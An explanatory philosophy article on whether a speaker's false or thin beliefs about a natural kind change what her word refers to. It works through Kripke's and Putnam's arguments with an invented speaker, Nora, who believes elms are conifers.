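# Whether false or incomplete beliefs about a kind defeat a speaker's meaning of the kind's term

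## What would it take for false beliefs to defeat a speaker's meaning?

A kind term is a general word for a kind of thing or stuff, such as "tiger", "gold" or "elm". Most people who use such words know little about the kinds, and some of what they believe is false. Philosophers of language disagree about whether this affects what those people mean by the words. In the middle of the twentieth century, the usual view was that a word stands for whatever fits the speaker's beliefs, so a badly mistaken speaker would be talking about something else, or about nothing. Kripke attacked that view for names in *Naming and Necessity*, his 1970 Princeton lectures, and extended the attack to words for natural kinds. Putnam argued along similar lines in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). The same question arises for computer systems that sort photographs or produce sentences, since they can also label a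 beech "elm".

Suppose Nora has inherited a house from an aunt who once wrote that an elm grew behind it. Nora tells a visitor, "There is an elm in the garden." She believes that elms are conifers, though they are broad-leaved trees. She could not tell an elm from a beech, and she has never knowingly seen an elm. Has she told the visitor that there is an elm in the garden?

### Four ways of falling short

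Nora has four shortcomings at once, but other speakers can have just one of them. Her belief that elms are conifers is false. If she corrected it, she would still believe too little, because her only remaining belief would be that elms are large trees, which is just as true of beeches and oaks. Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference*, discusses these two problems as error and ignorance. A speaker in error has to give up a belief, while an ignorant speaker may have only true beliefs and need more of them.

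Poor recognition means that Nora has trouble telling whether a tree in front of her is an elm. A student might learn from a textbook that elm leaves are lopsided at the base and still fail to pick out an elm on a walk, while a forester might pick one out every time without being able to say how. Lack of acquaintance is a separate matter, since a botanist can know a great deal about an extinct tree that no human ever encountered, and a city dweller can pass elms daily without learning anything about them. Nora may well have sat under an elm as a child and learned nothing about it.

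### What might fail

Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) lists natural kind terms, along with names and pronouns, among the expressions that philosophers widely presume to refer. Putnam defines the extension of a general term as the set of things the term is true of, so the extension of "elm" is the set of all elms. He warns that this is a considerable idealisation. "Elm" is also a word for a timber, so strictly a term has an extension only in one of its senses. Sets also have sharp boundaries, but many plants are neither clearly trees nor clearly something else, so an exact treatment would need "fuzzy" sets, to which things belong by degrees.

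The extension of Nora's word determines what would make her remark true. If the word applies to all and only elms, she is right if and only if there is an elm in the garden, and wrong if there are only spruces. If it applies to conifers, the spruces make her right. If it has no extension, no tree could make her right or wrong.

Even if Nora's word refers to elms, she may not have the same belief as a botanist who utters the same sentence. The phrases "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning, though they are true of the same animals on Putnam's assumption that every creature with one organ has the other. Beliefs can seem to differ in a similar way. In *A Puzzle About Belief*, Kripke (1979) describes Tom, a normal English speaker who accepts "Tully denounced Catiline" but not "Cicero denounced Catiline", because he does not know that both names belong to one Roman.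 The names have the same referent, but Tom seems to believe one thing and not the other. Kripke offers this as a puzzle and does not solve it, but it is enough to show that the same reference does not guarantee the same belief.

False beliefs might also defeat a speaker's understanding of the word, or competence with it. Putnam mentions in passing someone who has the concept of a wheel but does not know that the German word "Rad" expresses it. That person can think about wheels without knowing what "Rad" means. Nora may be in roughly the opposite position. Her word does refer to elms, but she may grasp it so poorly that a teacher would refuse to say she had learnt it.

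A fourth question is whether Nora knows what she is saying. Kripke gives a similar case about quarks. Anyone who knows how English speakers use "is called" knows that "Quarks are called 'quarks'" expresses a truth, provided "quarks" means something, but someone who has no idea what a quark is may not know which truth. Nora can likewise trust her aunt and be sure that her own sentence is true, yet have only a dim notion of what would make it true. In a weaker sense, she does know what she is saying. If asked what she said, she will reply that there is an elm in the garden, and that reply is correct if her word refers to elms.

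People easily confuse these questions. It is fair to say that Nora doesn't know what an elm is, but concluding that she cannot be talking about elms requires a further premise, that a word refers for a speaker only through what she understands by it. Showing that her word does refer to elms also leaves the other questions open, since her grasp of the word could still be too thin to count as understanding, and her belief could still differ from the one her listeners take her to have.

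### The word's referent and the speaker's target

A speaker may also have a particular thing in mind that her words do not fit. Kripke discusses the philosopher Keith Donnellan's example of a guest who says that the man over there with champagne in his glass is happy, when the man is drinking water. Kripke adds a case with a name, in which two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and remark that Jones is raking the leaves. In some sense they have referred to Smith, but "Jones", as they use it, still names Jones. Kripke calls what the word itself stands for the "semantic referent", and what the speaker wants to single out on that occasion the "speaker's referent".

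Suppose Nora waves at a spruce by the gate and says, "That elm needs pruning." She is talking about the spruce, and a visitor who follows her gesture will know which tree to prune. But this does not show whether "elm", as she uses it, has spruces in its extension. Kripke (1977), in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference*, similarly concluded that Donnellan's cases do not by themselves refute Bertrand Russell's theory of what descriptions mean. Whether Nora mistakenly applies "elm" to a spruce or happens to apply it to an elm, that use alone does not show whether the word's reference has changed.

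Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, doubts that there are two kinds of reference, and argues that the purpose Kripke wants speaker's reference to serve gives no reason to think there are. Bianchi also finds Kripke's definition incompatible with a popular project, named after the philosopher Paul Grice, that tries to explain what words refer to by what speakers refer to. The disagreement is more about how to classify the spruce case than about what happens in it. Both sides have to explain why the visitor prunes the tree that Nora wanted pruned and why a botanist would still correct her.

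### Why error should matter: the description theory

The premise that ties reference to understanding comes from the description theory, which holds that a word refers to whatever fits the description, or most of the cluster of descriptions, that the speaker associates with it. Kripke traces the theory to Gottlob Frege and Russell, though Raatikainen notes that it is unclear whether either held it in exactly this form. The simplest version pairs each word with one description. If "Joe Doakes" is short for "the man who corrupted Hadleyburg", then Joe Doakes is whoever corrupted Hadleyburg. The corresponding idea for general terms is much older. Putnam says ancient and medieval philosophers assumed that the concept behind a term was a conjunction of predicates, and hence a necessary and sufficient condition for the term to apply. "Elm" would be true of whatever is a tree, has broad leaves,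 and satisfies the other predicates. Positivists such as Rudolf Carnap also wanted the concept, at least ideally, to provide a way of recognising whether a given thing falls under it.

A name's meaning is hard to equate with a single description. Frege himself observed that one person may think of Aristotle as Plato's pupil and Alexander's teacher, while another thinks of him as the teacher of Alexander who came from Stagira. If "Aristotle" meant Alexander's teacher, nobody could discover that Aristotle had not taught Alexander, though historians surely might. In the 1950s John Searle and Peter Strawson proposed that a name is tied more loosely to a cluster of descriptions.

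Kripke's reconstruction of the cluster theory gives a weight to each property that the speaker believes the thing to have. The speaker must also believe that one of these properties, or several together, single the thing out. The word refers to whatever uniquely has most of the properties, by weight, and if nothing does, the word does not refer. Kripke adds a condition against circularity, because somebody who resolves to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk" has not determined whom the name refers to.

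Kripke set out this theory for names, but it also applies to kind terms if the candidates for reference are kinds. Suppose Nora believes that elms are trees, grow tall, are conifers, stay green all winter and bear cones, and that the five beliefs count equally. Elms fit only two of them. Spruces, firs and pines each fit all five, so they tie, and her "elm" refers to nothing. Now suppose she also believes that elms are the traditional Christmas tree in Britain. Only Norway spruce fits all six beliefs, so her word refers to Norway spruce. On this theory, then, enough error can leave a term without a referent or change what it refers to, depending on whether one other kind fits best. Kripke gives a parallel example for names. If a speaker's beliefs about Walter Scott turn out to be much more nearly true of Salvador Dalí, then on this theory the speaker's "Walter Scott" refers to Dalí.

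The cluster version tolerates some error, and how much depends on the weights. If Nora's aunt also told her that disease killed most of the large elms in Britain in the late twentieth century, and Nora gives that belief more weight than all the others combined, then elms fit her weighted beliefs best despite the cones. Kripke regards Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on the name "Moses" as a good example of the cluster idea. In them, Wittgenstein asked how much of the biblical story would have to prove false before he gave up a statement about Moses as false, and he named no figure.

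According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the classical theory predicts that reference fails when speakers do not associate a sufficiently precise description with a name. By the same reasoning, "a large tree" is too imprecise for "elm". On the basic theory, speakers who recognize a thing poorly or have never encountered it can still refer to it if they have a good enough description. Raatikainen mentions a broader version, which Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call the identification theory, on which speakers who can pick the thing out from others, as the forester can and Nora cannot, need not be able to describe it.

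### What made the theory attractive

Kripke thought the theory false but called the reasons for it "really very powerful". The main one concerns how speakers pick things out. John Stuart Mill held the alternative view, that a name has a bearer and no descriptive meaning, but he appears not to explain how a speaker's word comes to stand for one thing and not another. Nobody can now point to Napoleon, but a speaker who is asked whom they mean can answer that he was emperor of the French and lost at Waterloo, and this seems to settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both know a friend called Boris and the former prime minister of that name. A hearer who is unsure asks which Boris is meant, and the speaker's description decides. If Nora is asked the same sort of question, she will begin, "It's a kind of conifer." If a description decides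 which Boris a speaker means, it is hard to see at first why Nora's should not decide what she means.

The theory also uses descriptions to explain understanding. On this view, to understand a word is to know its meaning, the associated description expresses that meaning, and the word refers to whatever satisfies the description. Putnam identifies two assumptions behind this view. The first is that knowing what a term means is just a matter of being in a certain psychological state, in the narrow sense of a state that doesn't require anything to exist except the person in it. The second is that meaning determines extension, so terms with the same meaning are true of the same things. Together, they imply that a speaker's psychological state determines what her word is true of. Two people in exactly the same state could not use "elm" with different extensions, whatever grew around them. Putnam's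 essay argues that no notion of meaning satisfies both assumptions.

Descriptions were also attractive because they explain how identity statements can be informative. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" expresses a discovery, that the planet people saw in the evening is the one they saw in the morning, although both names refer to Venus. If a name meant only its bearer, the sentence would mean no more than "Venus is Venus". The discovery makes sense if each name has a different description behind it. Descriptions work the same way for kinds, so a country walker can learn something from "Gorse is furze". They help with Tom too, since he may simply associate one set of facts with "Cicero" and another with "Tully". They also make sense of talk about what does not exist, since "Santa Claus" can have a descriptive meaning without a bearer.

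A more cautious version of the theory loses some of these benefits. Kripke distinguishes the claim that a description gives a word's meaning from the weaker claim that it only determines the word's reference. The weaker claim still yields the same prediction about error, including in the Dalí case, so the problem with Nora remains. But it no longer readily explains identity and existence statements, because replacing the word with the description may change what the sentence means.

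Another problem is that if each speaker's own description gives the meaning, people who associate different facts with "Cicero" do not strictly speak the same language. Kripke points out that there is then no single fact that the sentence "Many people are unaware that Cicero is Tully" is about. Some later theorists therefore hold that the beliefs of the whole community determine the reference. Nora's mistake about conifers then hardly matters, since most of those beliefs belong to people better informed than she is, but her own state of mind no longer determines what she is talking about.

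Devitt objects that descriptivism puts "far too large an epistemic burden" on people who use language, and Raatikainen repeats the objection. Kripke held that ordinary speakers often fail to meet this burden but still refer. In a passage that deRosset (2022) presents to students, Putnam says that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but that his "elm" had the same extension as anyone else's. Kipper and Soysal still defend descriptivism. In *A Kripkean Argument for Descriptivism*, they argue that it follows from principles about speakers' intentions that Kripke himself plausibly accepted.

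## Can speakers refer to a kind they are wrong about?

Kripke uses examples to argue that people can refer without meeting the description theory's demands, and his first examples concern people's names. He supposes that the man in the street, if asked who Richard Feynman is, will say "a physicist or something". Feynman was then a leading theoretical physicist. The man need not think that this description picks out only one person, and he would have trouble telling Feynman from Murray Gell-Mann, another physicist of the day. Kripke thinks the man still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. Similarly, most people think of Cicero as a famous Roman orator without supposing that there was only one.

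A speaker's description may fit exactly one person and still fit the wrong one. Many people know nothing about the logician Kurt Gödel except that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagines that a man named Schmidt actually wrote the proof, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Schmidt would then be the only person who fits the description, so the description theory implies that people who know Gödel only for the theorem have been talking about Schmidt all along. Kripke answers that "we simply are not" talking about Schmidt.

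In numbered form, the argument about names is as follows.

1. On the description theory, a name refers to whoever uniquely fits most of what the speaker believes about its bearer, by weight. If nobody does, it refers to nobody.
2. Ignorance: what some speakers believe about Feynman fits many physicists equally well.
3. Error: if Schmidt had proved the theorem, what some speakers believe about Gödel would fit only Schmidt.
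4. The theory therefore implies that the first group's "Feynman" refers to nobody and that the second group's "Gödel" would refer to Schmidt.
5. But the first group does refer to Feynman, and the second would still refer to Gödel.
6. So the description theory is false.

The argument depends on the fifth step, which Kripke supports only by asking his audience to consider cases, some of them real. Many people know Giuseppe Peano as the discoverer of certain axioms for the natural numbers, but Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first and that Peano credited him in a footnote that readers ignored. Kripke had also often heard that Einstein invented the atomic bomb. Columbus is reputed to be the first person to realise that the earth was round, though some ancient Greek probably was. It would be odd to conclude that people who say "Columbus" are talking about the Greek.

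A mistaken description can also fit nobody. In another version of the Gödel story, a random scattering of atoms on a sheet of paper produced the proof, the proof contains a subtle mistake, and arithmetic is complete. Nobody then proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but the name "Gödel" still refers to a man, and people believe something false about him.

One reply is to change the description to "the man to whom people commonly attribute the theorem". Kripke objects that a speaker may be out of date. If most people now credit Dedekind with the axioms, a speaker who hasn't heard the news and still credits Peano does not refer to Dedekind when he says "Peano". The revised description is also circular if everybody relies on it, because people can attribute the theorem to Gödel only if they are already referring to him. Another reply is that the name is ambiguous. When a student says that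 Gödel used a certain technique at this step of the proof, he may seem to be talking about whoever wrote the proof, and so about Schmidt. Kripke compares this with the mistake about who was raking the leaves. The student may have the author in mind, but he will withdraw the remark when he learns the facts, and the name still refers to Gödel.

In *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, Devitt regrets that critics, including those who have surveyed ordinary speakers, concentrate on the Schmidt story. He thinks humdrum cases, such as Feynman and Columbus, matter much more. Anyone who rejects Kripke's verdict on either has to hold that many of the names people use every day fail to refer to their bearers, and Devitt knows of no philosopher who has accepted this.

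### Gold, tigers and cats

The argument about kinds has the same form.

1. On the description theory, a kind term refers to whichever kind uniquely fits most of what the speaker believes about it, by weight. If none does, it refers to nothing.
2. Ignorance: what some speakers believe about tungsten fits several metals equally well.
3. Error: the marks by which people identify gold or tigers could turn out not to belong to them, and could belong to something else.
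4. The theory therefore implies that the ignorant speakers' "tungsten" refers to nothing, and that in the cases of error "gold" and "tiger" would refer to nothing or to the wrong kind.
5. But "tungsten" does refer to tungsten, and the other two words would still refer to gold and to tigers.
6. So the description theory is false of kind terms.

Soames gives the tungsten example in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, where he lists "tungsten" with "bauxite", "obsidian", "wildebeest" and "pulsar" among the words he routinely uses for kinds he cannot uniquely describe. Kripke's examples mostly concern error. He begins with Immanuel Kant's claim that "Gold is a yellow metal" requires no experience beyond the concept of gold. He then imagines that the air in South Africa, Russia and other places with gold mines causes an optical illusion, so that the metal looks yellow but is really blue.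 Kripke thinks newspapers would then announce that gold had turned out to be blue, rather than that gold does not exist.

One dictionary describes the tiger as a large, carnivorous, four-footed feline, tawny yellow with blackish stripes and a white belly. The philosopher Paul Ziff pointed out that "a three-legged tiger" is not a contradiction. Defenders of the cluster theory can accept this, since an animal may lack one property on the list and have the rest. Kripke goes further and supposes that the explorers who first described tigers had seen a three-legged species, and that an optical illusion made the animals appear to have a fourth leg. He would conclude that tigers have three legs, not that there are no tigers. People could be wrong in this way about every property in the entry, and their mistaken beliefs would still be about tigers.

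An animal could also match the description without being a tiger. If explorers found creatures that looked exactly like tigers but were in fact reptiles, and the list of outward marks settled what "tiger" is true of, some tigers would be reptiles. Kripke thinks people would say that these creatures are not tigers, because they do not belong to the same species as the animals originally given the name. Iron pyrites, or fool's gold, is an actual case of this sort, since it looks like gold to the uninitiated but is a different substance. Combining the two tiger stories closely parallels the Schmidt case. If real tigers had none of the marks and the reptiles had all of them, the description theory would make "tiger" refer to the reptiles.

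Putnam had used a similar example in 1962, in which people discover that all cats are robots controlled by Martians. He thought that people would go on calling them cats. Kripke agrees that the natural conclusion would be that cats are not animals, though everyone had supposed they were. *The mad scientist meets the robot cats* (1996) connects the example with Putnam's distinction between the concept associated with a kind term and the term's extension. Everyone's concept of a cat might include being an animal, even if everything in the extension of "cat" were a machine.

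In these stories the whole community is mistaken, including the experts. The stories therefore also count against the suggestion that the community's beliefs, rather than Nora's, determine what "elm" refers to. That suggestion can explain Nora's mistake about conifers, but in the robot cat story nobody knows the truth until someone opens a cat up.

### Why a looser description does not obviously help

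The cluster theory tolerates enough error to account for a tiger that has lost a leg in an accident, but not for a species with none of the properties people ascribe to it. Kripke concludes that having most of the identifying properties is neither necessary nor sufficient for belonging to the kind.

Loosening the requirement can also make the problem of ignorance worse, because every kind that fits all of a speaker's beliefs also fits most of them, and other kinds may fit most but not all. If Nora believed only that elms are tall trees with broad leaves and winged seeds, her beliefs would already fit ashes and maples as well as elms. A rule that required only two of the three properties would also include beeches and oaks.

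A defender of the description theory could give nearly all the weight to a property that gold really has, such as the atomic number 79. But people talked about gold long before anyone had heard of atomic numbers, and most speakers today would not think of this one. Kripke adds that the theory of atomic structure could turn out to be false. In *Is Semantics Possible?*, Putnam (1970) grants that philosophers can always postulate a property of being gold, or of being a lemon, which everything in the kind has and nothing else does. Apart from such invented properties, he denies that calling something a member of a natural kind is just ascribing properties to it. An invented property does not help the description theory anyway, because saying that "gold" refers to whatever has the property of being gold does not explain how the word came to stand for that property.

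Descriptions also often depend on one another. Soames describes a speaker who knows Cicero only as the Roman orator who denounced a senator called Catiline, and knows Catiline only as the senator whom Cicero denounced. This speaker knows only that some orator denounced some senator. Similarly, someone could know beeches only as the trees people confuse with elms, and elms only as the trees people confuse with beeches. Soames thinks that many names and kind terms have descriptions that depend on one another in this way, and that nobody has shown how descriptions without such dependencies could fix what every word refers to.

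### What might have been, and what people might find out

Kripke has another argument against the description theory, usually called the modal argument because it concerns possibility and necessity. Aristotle taught Alexander the Great, but he might have taken up some other occupation. He would still have been Aristotle without being Alexander's teacher, so "Aristotle" cannot mean "Alexander's teacher". Kripke calls a name a "rigid designator", a word that stands for the same thing even when we talk about how things might have gone.

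The modal argument does not require anyone to be ignorant or mistaken. It applies even to a biographer who knows everything about Aristotle. It also leaves open whether a description determines whom the name refers to, as Kripke himself says. An astronomer could introduce "Hesperus" as a name for the body he sees in a certain part of the evening sky, and then say truly that Hesperus might never have been visible from Earth. Soames notes that a description theorist could also avoid the modal argument by adding "actually" to the description. "The man who actually taught Alexander" picks out the real teacher even when we discuss what would have happened if someone else had taught him. Soames thinks this move fails for other reasons, but adding "actually" also doesn't explain how a man who knows only that Feynman is a physicist can refer to him. So the argument from ignorance and error is the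 one that shows whether false belief changes reference.

Both arguments apply to gold, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose that iron pyrites had filled the mountains where people in fact find gold. Kripke would describe this as a situation in which those mountains contained no gold, not one in which gold was a compound. Given that gold is the element with atomic number 79, he thinks that nothing else could have been gold. This claim is about what could have been the case, and it can be true even if speakers have no false beliefs about gold. The blue gold story is about what people could find out about the metal they already have, and in that story their present beliefs are false.

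The same distinction removes an apparent conflict about cats. Kripke holds that if cats are animals, they could not have been anything else, while Putnam says that cats might turn out to be robots. *Could Cats Turn Out to Be Robots?* (1990) points out that the two claims are compatible if Putnam's "might" concerns what people could discover. It then raises a difficulty with this reading, since people already know that cats are not robots. Kripke's treatment of similar cases suggests an answer. People could have had exactly the evidence they now have while living among robots that looked and behaved like cats. They would have called the robots "cats" and believed the robots were animals. The argument from error requires only that their word would have referred to the robots.

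A philosopher can therefore accept the conclusion about error and reject Kripke's claims about necessity. Putnam did something close to this. *Externalism without Essentialism* describes his long commitment to semantic externalism about kind terms, the view that their reference depends partly on facts outside the individual. It also describes his later efforts to distance himself from Kripke's view that kinds have necessary properties.

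A third argument concerns what speakers know. *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011) calls it epistemic and lists it alongside the modal argument and the "semantic" argument, the one from ignorance and error. If a speaker's own beliefs fixed whom "Peano" refers to, the speaker could know without research that Peano, if he existed, discovered the axioms. Kripke objects that the sentence would then express a trivial truth, when it really expresses a misconception. Nora, too, can be wrong about elms only if she is already thinking about elms. If "elm", as she uses it, referred to Norway spruce because Norway spruce best fits her beliefs, her belief that elms are conifers would be true.

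Devitt considers the argument from ignorance and error by far the most powerful of Kripke's arguments against the description theory, and close to a "knock down" one. Early replies to Kripke concentrated instead on rigidity, which is part of the modal side of his case. In a textbook, Devitt and Kim Sterelny divided that side into two arguments. "Unwanted Necessity" is the charge that the description theory turns accidental facts about Aristotle into necessary ones, and "Lost Rigidity" is the charge that descriptions don't stand for the same thing in every possible situation.

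### How the word reaches the kind

If Nora's beliefs don't connect her word with elms, something else must. Kripke offers what he calls a "better picture", which philosophers have developed into the causal-historical theory. On this view, a word refers to whatever its first users attached it to, and later speakers acquire that reference from earlier ones. For example, parents name a baby and talk about her to their friends, who mention her to others. Eventually someone who has never met her and can't remember where he heard the name can use it to refer to her.

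With a kind term, the process begins when people attach the word to samples. Kripke imagines a ceremony, which he admits is artificial, where someone declares that gold is the substance found in all, or almost all, of the items over there. "Almost all" allows for some fool's gold among the items, which people can later throw out. Soames gives a fuller version for "water". The word stands for whatever property nearly all the samples share that explains their most noticeable features, such as being clear, being drinkable and freezing at a certain temperature. Nobody introduced "water" this way, but Soames thinks the word behaves much as if somebody had.

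A description can also fix a name's reference. The astronomer Le Verrier worked out that a planet was disturbing the orbits of others, and if he named it "Neptune" before anyone had observed it, he fixed the reference by describing its effects. In such a case, the description theory is right only about the act of naming, and later speakers need not know the description. Even the person who introduces a word can be wrong about the thing. Somebody could have introduced "Phosphorus" for "the morning star", thinking it was a star, and the name would still have referred to the planet he was looking at.

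The word then applies to anything of the same kind as the samples, including things that nobody has come across yet. People sort new items by the marks they noticed in the samples, but these marks are only a guide. Investigation may show that the samples never had some of them, or that the samples had them but not everything of the kind does. Some gold might turn out to be white, for instance. Kripke thinks that biologists who deny that whales are fish are correcting other people, not giving "fish" a new meaning. On this account, a whole community can be wrong about tigers and still refer to them, because its word is attached to the animals themselves.

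The samples may let people down, though. If they turn out to belong to two quite different substances, people may say that there are two kinds of gold, or they may stop using the word. A set of samples can also lead people to announce a new kind that does not exist. Suppose that explorers mistakenly think that some animals have a feature no known species has, and they name a new species on the strength of it. If the animals later prove to be members of a familiar species, Kripke would say that there is no such new species, even though the samples were all of one kind. (He leaves aside the fact that any sample belongs to several kinds at once.)

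Other speakers learn the word from those who already use it. Kripke says "gold" spreads in the same way as a person's name, so people who have seen little or no gold can still refer to it. Philosophers call this reference borrowing. Nora learned "elm" from her aunt and other people, who had learned it from others. If that chain goes back to people who attached the word to elms, she is talking about elms. Her belief that they are conifers doesn't affect this. Borrowing explains how one speaker can refer to a kind she is wrong about when others are right about it. Even if everyone is wrong, the word still refers to the kind because it was attached to the original samples.

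### The intention to keep the reference

Kripke holds that anyone who learns a name from another speaker must at that point intend to use it for whatever that speaker uses it for. A causal connection to the thing named is not enough by itself. Kripke imagines hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to his pet aardvark. His new use of the name is causally connected to the emperor, since he would not have chosen it if nobody had ever talked about Napoleon. But he and any friends who learn the name from him are referring to the aardvark, not the emperor.

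The condition works the same way for kinds. A paint manufacturer who names a shade of green "elm" because he likes the sound has taken the word without its reference. Nora keeps the reference because she intends to tell her visitor about whatever her aunt was writing about, and she can intend this while being wrong about what sort of tree it is.

How demanding the condition is depends on when a speaker must have the intention. According to Devitt, many philosophers have misread Kripke on this point. John Searle took him to mean that each time a speaker uses a name, she must intend to refer to whatever her source referred to, which would again require her to have a description in mind ("the thing that my aunt calls an elm"). Devitt answers that Kripke requires the intention only when she learns the word. After that, she has the ability to use it and need not remember her source or even know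 that she borrowed the word.

Kripke uses a case of mistaken memory to separate his view from Peter Strawson's, which also allowed one speaker's reference to depend on another's. A man learns "Cicero" from Smith and others, who use it for the Roman orator. He later comes to think he learnt it from Jones, who, unknown to him, uses the name for a German spy and has never heard of the orator. If the man's reference depended on the description "the person Jones calls 'Cicero'", he would be talking about the spy. Kripke says he is talking about the orator, because his reference depends on where he actually got the name, not where he thinks he got it. So false beliefs about a word's history, like false beliefs about its referent, do not change what a speaker refers to.

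Kripke does not claim to give sufficient conditions for reference. He imagines a teacher who tells a class that George Smith was the first man to square the circle, using his neighbour's name because it was the first that came to mind. A causal chain leads from the pupils back to the neighbour, but it isn't clear that they now have any beliefs about him. If the teacher instead says that Newton was the first person to think that a force pulls things to the earth, the pupils do have a false belief about Newton, even if they had never heard of him before. Kripke also takes for granted the intention to keep a word's reference, rather than trying to explain it in other terms. He allows that a precise version of his picture might turn out to be false too.

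### The step from names to kinds

Kripke later wrote that, once he had his view of names, it was "a short step" to see that similar remarks applied to natural kind terms. Critics have complained that he took this step with little argument. A person's name stands for one individual, but "tiger" is true of many animals, so it is not obvious what single thing the word could rigidly designate. In the lectures, Kripke says he will make even less effort to give an exact theory for kinds than he did for names.

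Devitt has the related reservation that Kripke's arguments about "tiger" and "gold" are closer to Unwanted Necessity than to ignorance and error, and he turns to Putnam's elms for a better example of ordinary ignorance. This seems fair for the mountains full of pyrites, but less so for the blue gold and the three-legged tigers, which are about error. Their weakness is that, like the Schmidt story, they are far-fetched. The layman's belief that whales are fish is an everyday mistake about a kind, but Kripke mentions it only in passing. Plenty of people have also believed that bats are blind or that spiders are insects, and nobody supposes that they were talking about other animals.

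Gray (2006), in *Natural phenomenon terms*, objects to the extension at a different point. Kripke applied his account to "light" and "heat" as well as to "gold". Gray accepts that the natural kind can determine what "gold" refers to, because there are actual cases of things that look like gold but are not, such as fool's gold, and of gold that does not look like gold, such as white gold. Visible light, however, is part of a continuous spectrum that also includes radio waves and X-rays, with no natural boundary around the part that people can see. If "light" referred to everything of the same kind as the first samples, X-rays would be light, but scientists do not call them that. Gray concludes that the word still depends on the description that fixed its reference, roughly "what affects our eyes in a certain way".

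Even if Gray is right about this, it does not follow that each speaker's own beliefs determine what she refers to. A blind man has never had the visual experiences that this description mentions. Kripke says the blind man refers to the same phenomenon as everyone else, though people may feel he has lost enough to have a different concept of it. Gray thinks he has the same concept but grasps it differently, because he uses "light" with the meaning sighted people have given it.

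## Can speakers mean a kind they cannot recognise or have never met?

A blind man relies on sighted people for the meaning of "light". Putnam argued that people with good eyesight rely on others in much the same way for "elm", "gold" and many other words. He was arguing against holding both that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state and that meaning determines extension. He described three cases in which he thought two people in the same psychological state use a word with different extensions.

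### Water on Twin Earth

Twin Earth is an imaginary planet almost exactly like Earth, and some of its inhabitants speak English. The liquid in its lakes is a different compound from H2O, with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures it looks, tastes and behaves like water, and people there call it "water". Visitors from Earth would at first assume that the word meant the same in both places. Putnam thinks that once they had analysed the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth "water" means XYZ.

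In 1750 no chemist on Earth or Twin Earth could have reported that the liquid called "water" was H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam imagines a typical English speaker of the time, Oscar, and his counterpart on Twin Earth, who has the same feelings and inner monologue. Oscar's word "water" was still true of H2O and his counterpart's was true of XYZ, just as in 1950. If somebody had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would have wrongly called it water.

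Putnam's argument that the word already had this extension in 1750 starts with someone who teaches the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water". She assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what her community calls "water", and will take the lesson back if it turns out to contain gin. If she is right, something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. Scientists may need a long time to find out whether two samples are the same liquid, and they can always discover that they were mistaken. Chemistry gave people a better way to apply this standard but did not change it. Putnam therefore calls "water" partly "indexical", like "I" and "here", whose reference depends on who is speaking and where. Roughly, water is whatever is the same liquid as the water around here.

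Since nobody in 1750 knew the chemistry, the difference between the two words must come from the liquids, not from other people's knowledge. A well-known flaw in the story is that human bodies contain a lot of water, so Oscar and his counterpart cannot be exact physical duplicates. Putnam also allowed that the two had the same beliefs, which became controversial. Burge replied that if their words differ, so do the beliefs they express with them. Wagner reports in *Mind ain't in the head* that Putnam credited an essay by John McDowell with helping persuade him to extend his conclusion from words to thoughts.

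### Aluminium, elms and beeches

Putnam's second case concerns two metals. He supposes that pans can be made of molybdenum and that only an expert could tell them from aluminium ones. On Twin Earth, molybdenum is common, aluminium is rare and the two names are swapped, so people there cook in "aluminium" pans made of molybdenum. A layman on Earth and a layman on Twin Earth may be in the same psychological state when they say "aluminium", but the first is talking about aluminium and the second about molybdenum. Unlike in the 1750 case, any metallurgist could easily discover the difference, so the rest of the community doesn't share the laymen's ignorance.

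In the third case, which begins on Earth, Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech and admitted that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. He says English speakers usually think of an elm as just a common deciduous tree, a description that fits a beech equally well. If his concept determined the extension of each word, "elm" and "beech" would have the same extension when he used them, and he could correctly call a beech an elm, but in fact that would be a mistake. This is the most ordinary of the three cases, because many people know both words but have trouble telling the trees apart.

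A critic could still look for some difference in Putnam's mind, such as his knowledge that elms and beeches are different species or his use of a different word for each. Putnam replies by supposing that the names of the two trees are switched on Twin Earth. His duplicate there is identical to him molecule for molecule, makes the same sounds and has the same dispositions, but the duplicate's "elm" applies to beeches. Neither man contains any elm wood, so the problem about water in the body does not arise. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

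The critic has to deny that the two men's words differ in extension. She might say that each man's "elm" is true of elms and beeches alike, since neither man can tell the two trees apart. But then Putnam would be right if he pointed at a beech on Earth and said "That's an elm", and he would have no reason to apologise when a gardener corrected him.

Putnam's beliefs about elms were true but fitted other trees too, while Nora also believes, falsely, that elms are conifers. His case shows that her trouble recognising elms need not change what her word refers to, but it doesn't address her false belief, as Kripke's cases do.

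### The division of linguistic labour

Putnam explains the two metals and the two trees by what he calls the division of linguistic labour. He compares a community to a factory in which some people have the job of wearing gold wedding rings, others sell the rings, and others can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word "gold", but only the last group needs a test for the metal. A bride who wants a ring of real gold relies on a jeweller, who may rely on an assayer. Together they have everything philosophers had expected to find in each speaker's mind, including a way of recognising gold.

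Not every word works like this. Putnam thinks "chair" doesn't, because people don't need to consult anyone about chairs. The arrangement also depends on an ordinary division of labour. If the only people with any use for the word "gold" were those who could test for it, nobody would need to rely on anyone else's test. "Water" has come to depend on experts. Adults today can recognise water in normal conditions, but only a few can tell it from liquids that closely resemble it, and before chemistry nobody could. Putnam proposed, as a hypothesis for sociolinguists to test, that every linguistic community has some words whose tests only some of their users know.

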